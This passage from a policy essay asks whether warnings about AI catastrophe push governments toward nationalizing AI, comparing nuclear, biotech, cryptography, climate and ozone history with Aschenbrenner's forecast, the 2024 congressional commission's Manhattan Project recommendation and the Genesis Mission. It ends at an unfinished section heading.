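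The article also explains why such a failure is hard to undo. While a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies and alliances depend on it. Nuclear deterrence probably makes major wars rarer, which benefits today's leaders and citizens, but later generations bear most of the risk that it will break down. The author thinks the same could happen with AI if each further step looked profitable and only slightly dangerous.

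The humanity framing could also trouble critics of state control. Had it won, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have taken the dangerous parts of the atomic industry out of private hands everywhere and given them to an international monopoly. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a related doubt about Sears's earlier work, asking in their subtitle whether such a policy means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". A government warned that AI threatens all of humanity might still conclude that private companies should not own it.

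### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The loss of ozone would cause more skin cancer and cataracts and put crops and sea life at risk. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and resisted further limits. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted.

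Some members of the Reagan administration still opposed a strong treaty. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, was widely reported to favour hats and sunglasses for protection instead. But the government's own studies found that preventing cancers would be worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost, and Reagan sided with the negotiators. DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted the need for international limits in 1986 and stood to sell the substitutes.

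Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and gave poorer countries ten more years. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to help poorer countries change over. China joined the following year, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. Scientists advising the treaty's members expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

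People who want governments to treat AI as a danger to everyone often cite ozone depletion, where experts warned of the danger, rival powers reached an agreement, and the danger receded. Hough, writing on ecological security, treats ozone depletion as a threat to people rather than to states.

Governments probably did not securitize the ozone layer, though. They used production limits, trade rules and a fund, and the United States reached its position partly by comparing costs with benefits, all of which is normal in ordinary regulation. The humanity framing also had no national framing to compete with, because no army depended on CFCs and no government feared that a rival would grow powerful by making more of them. The case is good evidence that states can deal with a global danger when the remedy is cheap and does not affect military power, but much weaker evidence of what they will do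 with a technology that their generals want.

### Futerman against Aschenbrenner

Sears's thesis entered the debate over AI policy in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted superintelligence within the decade and a US government project to build it. Gideon Futerman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, replied in July that Aschenbrenner was making exactly the kind of case that Sears had found ends in failure.

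Futerman counts 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He says he loses the most sleep over the thought of China or another adversary stealing an advanced model at the decisive moment. Futerman reads the essays as treating another country as the enemy, and argues that someone who wanted to protect humanity would have described superintelligence itself as the threat.

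His more ambitious claim is that the forecast helps bring about what it predicts. Aschenbrenner himself says superintelligence will be enormously expensive. A government will spend that much only if it believes national survival is at stake, so an author who persuades officials of this makes the project more likely. Once they believe it, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. American leaders feared a "missile gap" in the late 1950s when the United States was ahead, and the Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany would not have a bomb.

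Futerman thinks this also undermines Aschenbrenner's plan for safety, which is to win a lead of a year or two and use part of it to make the technology safe. Officials who have been told for years that national survival depends on supremacy in AI won't want to slow down when they are ahead unless they first stop believing it.

The argument about self-fulfilment is plausible, and the missile gap and the Manhattan Project support its claim about imaginary races. But Futerman, writing a month after these essays appeared, had little evidence that they had changed policy. He acknowledged that an article in *The Economist* about "situational awareness" had not mentioned Aschenbrenner. His stronger point is that expert communities have tried to influence such debates before, succeeding over the ozone layer and failing over the bomb.

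Futerman and Sacks also blame different people. Sacks objects to executives who say that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, while Futerman wants more warnings of catastrophe, provided they describe a threat to all of humanity. If Futerman is right, critics of the warnings are correct that words can lead to state control but wrong about which words do.

### The replies

Several of Futerman's readers disagreed, and one found a flaw in the argument. Futerman had written that a national framing was dangerous by definition because it leads to macrosecuritization failure, meaning that states don't deal with the threat. The reader replied that a definition can't prove facts about the world. Futerman conceded that he had put it badly and that the definition was slippery, since states could respond well to a danger without ever having accepted it as a threat to humanity. The ozone treaty looks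 like an example.

Without the definition, only a historical pattern remains, in which governments that spoke of national survival mostly failed to remove the common danger. Rivalry may explain both the framing and the failure, since governments that already fear each other will describe a new weapon in national terms and also refuse to cooperate over it. Sears's own list of influences begins with the distribution of power between states, which no speaker chooses. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which the rivalry was equally strong but the framing differed.

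Such cases are scarce, since Sears studied only three of his ten in depth. Scholars also disagree about which ones succeeded. Futerman counts nuclear non-proliferation as at least a partial success, while Uchaev (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded and that researchers have struggled to explain why.

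Biological weapons are just as hard to score. President Nixon gave up America's in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and a 1972 treaty banned them for every country that signed. The treaty didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme afterwards. This counts as a success if the test is agreement between the great powers, but as half a success at best under Sears's requirement that states do enough to reduce the danger. With so few cases and such loose scoring, his finding is better treated as a well-informed suspicion than as a law.

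The most important objection for policy is that cooperation with China may not be possible, whatever anyone says. One reader had moved toward Aschenbrenner's side for a similar reason, but one concerning domestic politics. He saw political opposition to every sensible measure and thought national security officials might be the only people with enough influence over Republicans to get anything done. Futerman shared some of this pessimism but disagreed with the conclusion. If states would not act for humanity, he preferred technical standards, testing and ordinary law to a national security programme, which he considered one of the worst remaining options.

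Futerman's case for cooperation rests on a difference from 1946. The United States already had the bomb then, and the Soviet Union would not give up building its own while the Americans had one. Nobody has superintelligence yet. If it could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believes, each side would have reason to fear being attacked before it finished building superintelligence, and so reason to agree that neither should build it. The argument is sound if each government can check what the other is doing, but software is much easier to hide than a uranium plant. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 shows that the two can at least talk while they compete.

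### What the warner can choose

People who warn about AI danger can choose whether to name a rival. Amodei's call for a decisive lead over China makes it easy for officials to see a threat to the nation. But officials can also name a rival themselves when the warning doesn't. The British government did something like this when it shifted the focus of an institute founded amid talk of extinction toward hostile states and criminals.

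A technology's military usefulness depends less on how people describe it. The atomic bomb was useful to armies, Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military use, and CFCs had none. The results of the three cases roughly follow that order. AI is useful to armies whatever its makers say about it, but they have some choice over which property to stress. Saying that AI is as powerful as a nuclear weapon implies that a country is better off having it first, while saying that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence implies that having it first would be no protection.

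Aschenbrenner disagrees with many of the warners on this point. He thinks researchers could solve the problem of control within months if the United States had a large enough lead. On that assumption, the main danger is losing the race, which is a danger to the nation. If he is wrong, the winner is in as much trouble as the loser. Whether an official hears a warning as a threat to the nation or to humanity probably depends more on his view of this technical question than on whether the warning mentions humanity. In their memo, Altman and Brockman doubt that people could control even a perfectly aligned AI. That doubt gives a government less reason to want to be first than the nuclear comparison does.

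People who warn of a danger can also choose their audience, but only to a degree. Vuori, who has studied the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, finds that it achieved more by describing the harm to individual people than earlier campaigns had by warning of the end of civilization. The campaign won support among states without nuclear weapons and got its treaty in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. AI companies can similarly address the United Nations or the public abroad, but only a few governments could limit them, and for American companies that mainly means the US government. The officials they need to persuade there have legal powers that are mostly for national defence.

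The third premise is therefore largely true, but the way people phrase their warnings has little to do with why. They cannot affect the distribution of power, one of the three influences Sears identified, and they compete with generals, rival companies and presidential advisers to shape another, what leaders believe. Officials will probably bring up China even if a warning mentions only extinction. People who warn of extinction but also call for a lead over China bear more of the responsibility for a national response, because they have argued for part of it.

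## Earlier alarms and the state programmes that did or did not follow

Scientists have warned governments about dangerous technologies several times since the 1930s, and sometimes a large state programme followed. People cite the atomic bomb most often, because it began with a warning and ended in a state monopoly seven years later. But other events in those years probably mattered more than the warning.

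### From a letter to a programme

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and spent the next few years trying to keep the idea secret. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin. Szilard, by then in New York, urged other physicists not to publish their work on fission, but a group in Paris published theirs anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Katja Grace's finding that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, though they probably contributed to later censorship.

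Szilard then turned to the American government because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. He and Albert Einstein wrote a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reprints it. Einstein called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable" but thought they might be too heavy for aircraft to carry. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He asked only that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person to keep in touch with the physicists, help secure uranium ore, and raise research money from private donors if the universities ran short.

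Roosevelt did not receive the letter until October. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, he worried at first about the cost, but agreed over breakfast the next morning to have a committee study uranium. In February 1940 the government spent its first money on the work, $6,000 for materials. Private foundations still paid for most of the research that year. In June Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, took charge of military research. He stopped the publication of articles on uranium, as Szilard had wanted, but also barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee.

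By 1941 leading American physicists were complaining that the committee was too slow and that Germany must be making progress. Bush wanted evidence that uranium would be useful in a war that might come soon. Two National Academy of Sciences reviews, in May and July, did not provide any. By then, almost two years of fear of a German bomb had produced only a small research effort.

In July 1941 Bush received the evidence he wanted, a draft report from the MAUD Committee, which Britain had set up to find out whether a bomb was possible. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Gosling treats this report as the turning point. The report drew on calculations by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain who had started work without being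 prompted by Szilard's letter.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but the prospect of a workable weapon changed his mind. "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," he said that September (Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

Roosevelt still moved in stages. On 9 October he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* dates his go-ahead to 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. The Army took over construction that summer, and in December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants at an estimated cost of $500 million. By the end of the war the project had cost about $2.2 billion.

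The letter may have saved some months by giving the physicists a contact in Washington and a little money. But if Szilard had never written, the MAUD report would probably still have reached Bush, and Japan would still have attacked. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Stalin allowed a small project, but ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. In both countries, a warning led to research, and leaders committed huge sums only when they had much better evidence that the weapon would work.

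### The monopoly and its loosening

After the war Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in October 1945 for a bill that gave a new commission sweeping powers. According to Gosling, they argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Many project scientists attacked the bill, but mainly over military control and prison terms of up to ten years for security breaches. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative put civilians in charge, and Truman signed it in August 1946.

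The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims. Yet it banned private ownership of plants that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb. It also transferred all fissionable material to a new Atomic Energy Commission, with owners entitled to compensation. Private research could continue, using small amounts of material lent by the Commission. Secrecy rules covered information about weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, even if the information came from private scientists.

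This is good historical evidence for the critics' fourth premise, that officials respond to danger by taking control. The officials argued openly that the danger justified a government monopoly, and Congress accepted most of what they wanted. But two cities had already been destroyed, so nobody needed a scientist's warning to believe in the danger. The government had also paid for the plants and owned them, so Congress was deciding whether to let private companies into a state industry. Taking over an existing private industry would have been a harder decision.

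Eight years later, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress opened much of the field to business. Companies could now own reactors if the Commission licensed them, but the government kept ownership of the fuel, and Congress did not allow private ownership of it until 1964. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, and one commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". They also wanted to show that atomic energy could do some good.

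Greater danger does not always lead to tighter state control. Congress relaxed the government's monopoly on atomic energy in 1954, although both superpowers had by then tested thermonuclear devices far more destructive than the bombs of 1945. Rivalry with other countries had been a reason for state control in 1946, but secrecy now seemed to be holding the country back, and officials thought private companies would help it beat its rivals.

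Companies were slow to invest in reactors because they were expensive and had little chance of making an early profit, so some Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself. A bill to do this narrowly failed in 1956. By then the Commission was making weapons, promoting civilian power and regulating its safety, which Walker and Wellock consider incompatible duties. They write that putting weapons and promotion first gradually damaged public confidence in the Commission's safety work.

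### Races against nobody

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, argued that two generations of American experts had sped up the development of dangerous weapons because they misjudged their rivals. The physicists of the Manhattan Project believed they were racing Hitler. But German leaders decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, partly because it would take too long to affect the war and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Allies learned this only late in the war. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over this discovery. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Einstein's later remark that he would never have "lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail.

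Belfield's other case is the missile gap. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The next month the Gaither committee, a group of experts appointed by President Eisenhower, warned him that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Around this time, Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, where he read secret estimates that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. He and other young analysts did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to use it. In 1961, by his account, new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States about forty.

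Secrecy allowed the mistake to persist. The Army and Navy had doubted the Air Force's figures, but few people outside the government could examine the evidence, and officials classified the corrected estimate above top secret. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem and had made the world less safe. Even after the correction, the United States continued its build-up, deploying a thousand Minuteman missiles on top of those it already had.

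Belfield estimates that the physicists brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile scare brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses. A decade is plausible if the comparison is with a world where no large group of scientists pressed for the bomb or agreed to build it, but it is much too high for the effect of Einstein's letter alone. The five-year figure probably overstates the experts' influence, because Eisenhower had made the intercontinental missile a top priority two years before the Gaither committee reported in 1957.

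His account shows that a warning can do more harm when it is about a rival. Szilard was right about the weapon but wrong about the state of the German programme. Belfield worried that people who fear AI might make the same mistake about China and call for a state-funded "sprint" of their own.

### Advisers who asked for restraint

The debate over the hydrogen bomb put scientists in a position closer to that of most people who warn about AI. After the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb. The Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort, and most of them warned that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide. In January 1950 Truman ordered the Commission to speed up the work (Buck, 1983, *A History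 of the Atomic Energy Commission*).

The advisers described a terrible weapon and asked the government to hold back, but Truman went ahead. Their warning is a poor explanation of his decision, because the Soviet test came before the warning, several prominent physicists were lobbying for the weapon, and the government already owned the laboratories. Their description of the bomb's power may also have helped the weapon's supporters, since Truman would not want the Soviet Union alone to have a weapon that could destroy whole cities.

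### Genes, codes and climate

Biologists who asked for limits in the 1970s had more success. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape the laboratory. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

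The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies were free to ignore them but mostly followed them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and members of Congress introduced several bills, none of which passed. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years as experience made the early fears look exaggerated. No American agency took over the research.

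The Soviet government brought genetic engineering into a secret weapons programme, which it had begun to expand before the Asilomar meeting. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the treaty against biological weapons. So the military use of the technology did not depend on public alarm about laboratory accidents. In the United States, which had given up biological weapons, officials could treat the same science as a matter of laboratory safety.

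With cryptography, the warnings came from the state. The NSA had dominated American work on codes until academics began to publish important results in the mid-1970s, including a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its members' publications might violate weapons export rules. The next year the government put secrecy orders on two inventions from outside the government, but withdrew them after protests. The NSA's director argued publicly that open research could damage national security, and some researchers agreed to let the agency see their papers before publication.

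The larger attempts at control did not last. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a copy of each key, but hardly anyone wanted it. Export limits weakened commercial products for years, until the government lifted most of the limits in 2000. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, the software was available abroad, and judges had begun to treat computer code as protected speech. The NSA kept control of its own research but could not stop outsiders from making and selling encryption of their own. British government cryptographers had discovered the main academic ideas first and kept them secret, but academics found them independently.

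Climate scientists and their allies have used the language of security for decades. In 1988 an international conference in Toronto warned that the eventual consequences of changing the atmosphere could be second only to global nuclear war. It called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 20% by 2005. The UN Security Council held its first debate on climate in 2007, and Britain's House of Commons declared an emergency in 2019. Governments mostly responded with treaties, subsidies, taxes and technical standards. In 2022 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to support making heat pumps and solar equipment, but he did not declare a national emergency.

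The Toronto statement is some evidence against Sacks's claim that comparing a technology to nuclear weapons invites nationalization. It made a similar comparison, and no Western government seized its coal or oil companies as a result. Many other states have taken over their oil companies, but generally for revenue and control of supply. But carbon dioxide isn't a weapon, so the comparison gave generals no reason to want it.

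### The cases side by side

| Case | What the warners asked for | War or rival | Military value | Who paid for the research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–54 | Secrecy among scientists, then official help with research | World war and fear of a German bomb | Very high, but uncertain until 1941 | Universities and foundations, then the state | Full programme in 1942, monopoly in 1946, partial opening in 1954 |
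| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No all-out effort | Soviet Union | Very high | The state | Faster state programme |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | More missiles, sooner | Soviet Union, with an imaginary lead | Very high | The state, through contractors | Larger build-up of missiles |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A pause and safety rules | Little sense of a race in the United States | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Mostly the state | Research guidelines |
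| Public cryptography, 1977–2000 | Limits on publication and export, at officials' request | Soviet Union, later also criminals and terrorists | High for intelligence | Universities, public grants and companies | Years of export limits, but no lasting control of research |
| Climate change, since 1988 | Lower emissions | No military rival behind the threat | Low | Mostly the state | Treaties, subsidies and regulation |

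The large state programmes correlate much more closely with military value and the presence of a rival than with what the warners asked for. The atomic physicists and the missile analysts wanted government action, while Oppenheimer's committee wanted restraint, and all three episodes ended with more weapons. Where American officials saw little military use, as with recombinant DNA, warnings led to ordinary rules. The ozone treaty also fits this pattern.

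Cryptography shows that a rival and military value are not enough to bring a technology under state control. The government had a rival, cryptography had military value, and the most advanced research was already the government's own. But a professor could do important work with pencil and paper, and anyone could copy the finished software. The atomic bomb needed factories that only a government would pay for in wartime. The largest AI models need enormous data centres, as the bomb needed factories, but a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy, like cryptographic software.

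Frontier AI also differs from the atomic case in its funding, most of which has come from private investors and the companies' customers. The American government controlled atomic plants in 1946 because it had built them, and the NIH could impose its rules because laboratories wanted its grants. Private funding doesn't prevent a government from taking control of AI, but it removes the easiest way to do so.

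### Asking for a programme and asking for limits

The comparison between AI and the bomb is imperfect because Szilard asked the government to support research, while most people who warn about AI ask it to limit the companies. But Szilard also asked for restraint. He began by asking physicists to keep quiet, and turned to the government as his fear of Germany grew. In July 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan unless it had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. The petition never reached Truman. Officials eventually gave Szilard the programme he wanted, but he then had no power to limit its use.

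Some of the people who warn about AI also wanted a programme to build it, although a private one. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", and OpenAI followed later that year. Conant had made the same argument about Germany and the atomic bomb in 1941. Altman now also asks for limits on AI, but an official who wants a state programme can still quote his argument about rivals and leave out his call for limits.

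The difference holds better for researchers who want a general halt and have no company to protect. They are more like Berg's group, or like Oppenheimer's committee if officials have already decided that they need the weapon. No request for limits caused a state takeover in the cases here. The hydrogen bomb comes closest, but the Soviet test explains Truman's decision better than the request for limits does. This is some evidence against the claim that warnings cause takeovers. It is weaker evidence against the claim that warnings speed up a move toward state control, because the 1939 letter probably sped one up a little.

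These six cases can't settle the matter, partly because they aren't all independent. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap involved the same government, the same Cold War institutions and some of the same people. Historians are also more likely to notice alarms that led to a famous weapon than those that officials filed and forgot. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because a difference may show why an old policy would fail. The main difference here is that no earlier case combined great military value, a strong foreign rival, mostly private funding and developers who themselves ask the state for limits, as AI does.

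## The calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2015 Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which became a private company. By 2024 other people wanted the US government to run such a project. Critics of the warnings fear a centralized project most, so if talk of catastrophe leads to state control, it should appear among the reasons that supporters of a government project gave.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

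Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted in its chapter *IV. The Project* that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't think this required literal nationalization. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and could return to civilian products after the most dangerous years.

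Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he predicts the project without necessarily recommending it. But he does recommend it when he writes that it is "the only sane one" of the available options, and that if it is coming anyway, it had better come early. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* is right that he "both calls for and expects" it.

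He gives four main reasons. Private companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and he thinks this alone is nearly enough to require a government project. A chief executive who commanded a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Commercial competition would push companies to rush through the period when AI is hardest to control. Finally, the United States has to beat China and then stop other countries from building superintelligences of their own.

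Aschenbrenner therefore gives the danger of AI, alongside the race, as a reason for a state project. He writes that the companies admit their work could end in catastrophe, but have not shown the competence or seriousness needed for "what they themselves acknowledge they are building". Of all the texts that call for a state project, this passage gives Sacks the most support, because Aschenbrenner knew the industry, believed its leaders' warnings, and concluded that they should not be in charge.

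Warnings play a much smaller part in his account of how the project will come about. He compares AI to Covid. He recalls that almost nobody took the virus seriously in late February 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. He expects officials to ignore AI in the same way until something frightens them, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies. He also notes that other physicists mocked Szilard's pleas for secrecy. If he is right, warnings help make the case for a state project, but officials will act only in response to events.

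The calls for a Manhattan Project led to no measure that could test whether such warnings bring about government control. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028, so he may still be right.

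### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024 the commission's twelve members unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which first recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

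The commissioners proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that obliges companies to fill certain government orders before their other work. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts, as he said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had. Companies did build and run much of the Manhattan Project, but the government owned the plants, so the Commission's version would have left AI companies owning far more than its name suggests.

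In their summary, the commissioners justified an interest in new technologies on grounds of rivalry and economic gain, saying that whichever country leads in them will "tip the balance of power in its favor and reap economic benefits". The recommendation itself does not mention any danger from AI. When Axios asked Kuiken about the fear that people could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" that would need discussion. He answered a question about a danger to everyone by comparing two governments. This is good evidence for the critics' third premise, but it also suggests that the warning had not influenced him much.

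The evidence of a race was thin. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Commission's summary puts the United States ahead in AI models, computing power and advanced chips. It describes many Chinese efforts to develop advanced models, but no programme to build AGI. Kuiken told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume China might surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected. This is sensible advice about preparing for surprises, but as a reason for a crash programme it has the same weakness as the missile gap, because no evidence about the rival could count against it.

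The Commission would probably have made the recommendation without the warnings of catastrophe, since its job is to report on China. People who fear AGI may have helped indirectly by spreading the idea that it would be extremely powerful. The commissioners described AGI as a technology that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", and they could hardly have thought it worth a Manhattan Project without believing something like this. But people who sell AGI had spread the same idea, and their claims would have served the commissioners as well as the warnings.

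*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers how the government could set up and secure a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its case rests mostly on the danger that China will steal the technology through espionage, and it claims that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. A company could answer this argument by showing that its security was good enough, without addressing the risk of extinction.

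### The Genesis Mission

President Trump made the same comparison a year after the Commission did. In his order of 24 November 2025, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison partly reflected the history of the Department of Energy, which he put in charge. According to the order, the department and its laboratories grew out of the wartime project.

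Trump's stated reasons were the race for "global technology dominance" and several benefits: faster science, national security, energy, more productive workers and a better return on public research money. The order does not mention AGI or treat AI itself as a danger. Its security rules are meant to protect federal data and computers.

The officials who carry out the Mission give similar reasons. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Darío Gil, the under secretary of energy who directs it, complained that people talk too much about the AI, when the point is "AI for something — for science, for engineering". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that, at a public event in February 2026, he noted that many people in AI worry about the risks of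 scaling these systems quickly. He expected progress in fusion and quantum computing to win them over. Gil thus justified the programme without the warnings, which he treated as a reason some people might stay away from it.

Funding for the mission came slowly. Scientific American pointed out that the order set no budget and appeared amid large cuts to federal research. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy announced its first awards that December, worth just over $320 million. The White House announced a much larger sum in July 2026 in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies had promised to contribute to work on 18 challenges, ranging from childhood cancer to the electricity grid. The release quotes a dozen officials, none of whom describes AI as dangerous.

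Three of the Mission's 18 challenges concern nuclear weapons, including one to speed up the design, testing and certification of their components. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists classified AI development among the tasks of the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal. The Department of War expected to commit more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in the next, according to GovConWire. The Mission therefore brings AI into weapons laboratories, but these already belonged to the government, so this takes nothing away from the companies.

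Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office in the Department of Energy, as FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in late November 2026. A paper from the House Science Committee shows that the administration had taken this sum from the department's ordinary science budget, which the House bill restored. Congress may therefore have refused more to protect existing research than because of its views on AI. The Senate's draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work, but no final bill had passed, and Gil said, "We are limited by funding."

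By then the Mission had produced a working platform and many small projects. At a summit in July the department showed a recorded demonstration, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Researchers sign in once and can then use commercial AI models, simulation tools and the laboratories' data. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* counts 297 projects begun by November. Companies had promised $2.5 billion worth of computing, model access and other help. A Department of Energy timeline (2026) also lists new supercomputers that the department is building with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia.

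Almost none of this resembles what the Commission asked for. The state is mostly a customer and partner of companies that include OpenAI and Anthropic, and MeriTalk reports that the teams typically keep ownership of what they invent. Congress did roughly the opposite with atomic energy in 1946. The Department of Energy's budget request mentions 2026 funds for "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models", which sounds closer to frontier AI work, but the stated purpose is scientific research in partnership with private companies.

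The spending is also much smaller. The New Atlantis repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of national income in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year today. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, they would spend only a twentieth of that.

Foreign governments could still misread the Genesis Mission. Since Trump's September 2026 order on what to call the technology, accounts of Genesis have begun to use "superintelligence" for AI in general. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*, for example, refers to $2.5 billion in "superintelligence tools and computing resources". The phrase describes the same commercial models and computers as before. An official in Beijing who read it next to the president's comparison with the Manhattan Project might well conclude that Washington had started building superintelligence.

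The fourth question, whether the measure would have happened without the warnings, is easiest to answer for Genesis. A government that wants faster science and owns 17 national laboratories has enough reason to put AI in them even without such warnings.

### A warning of catastrophe that opposes the project

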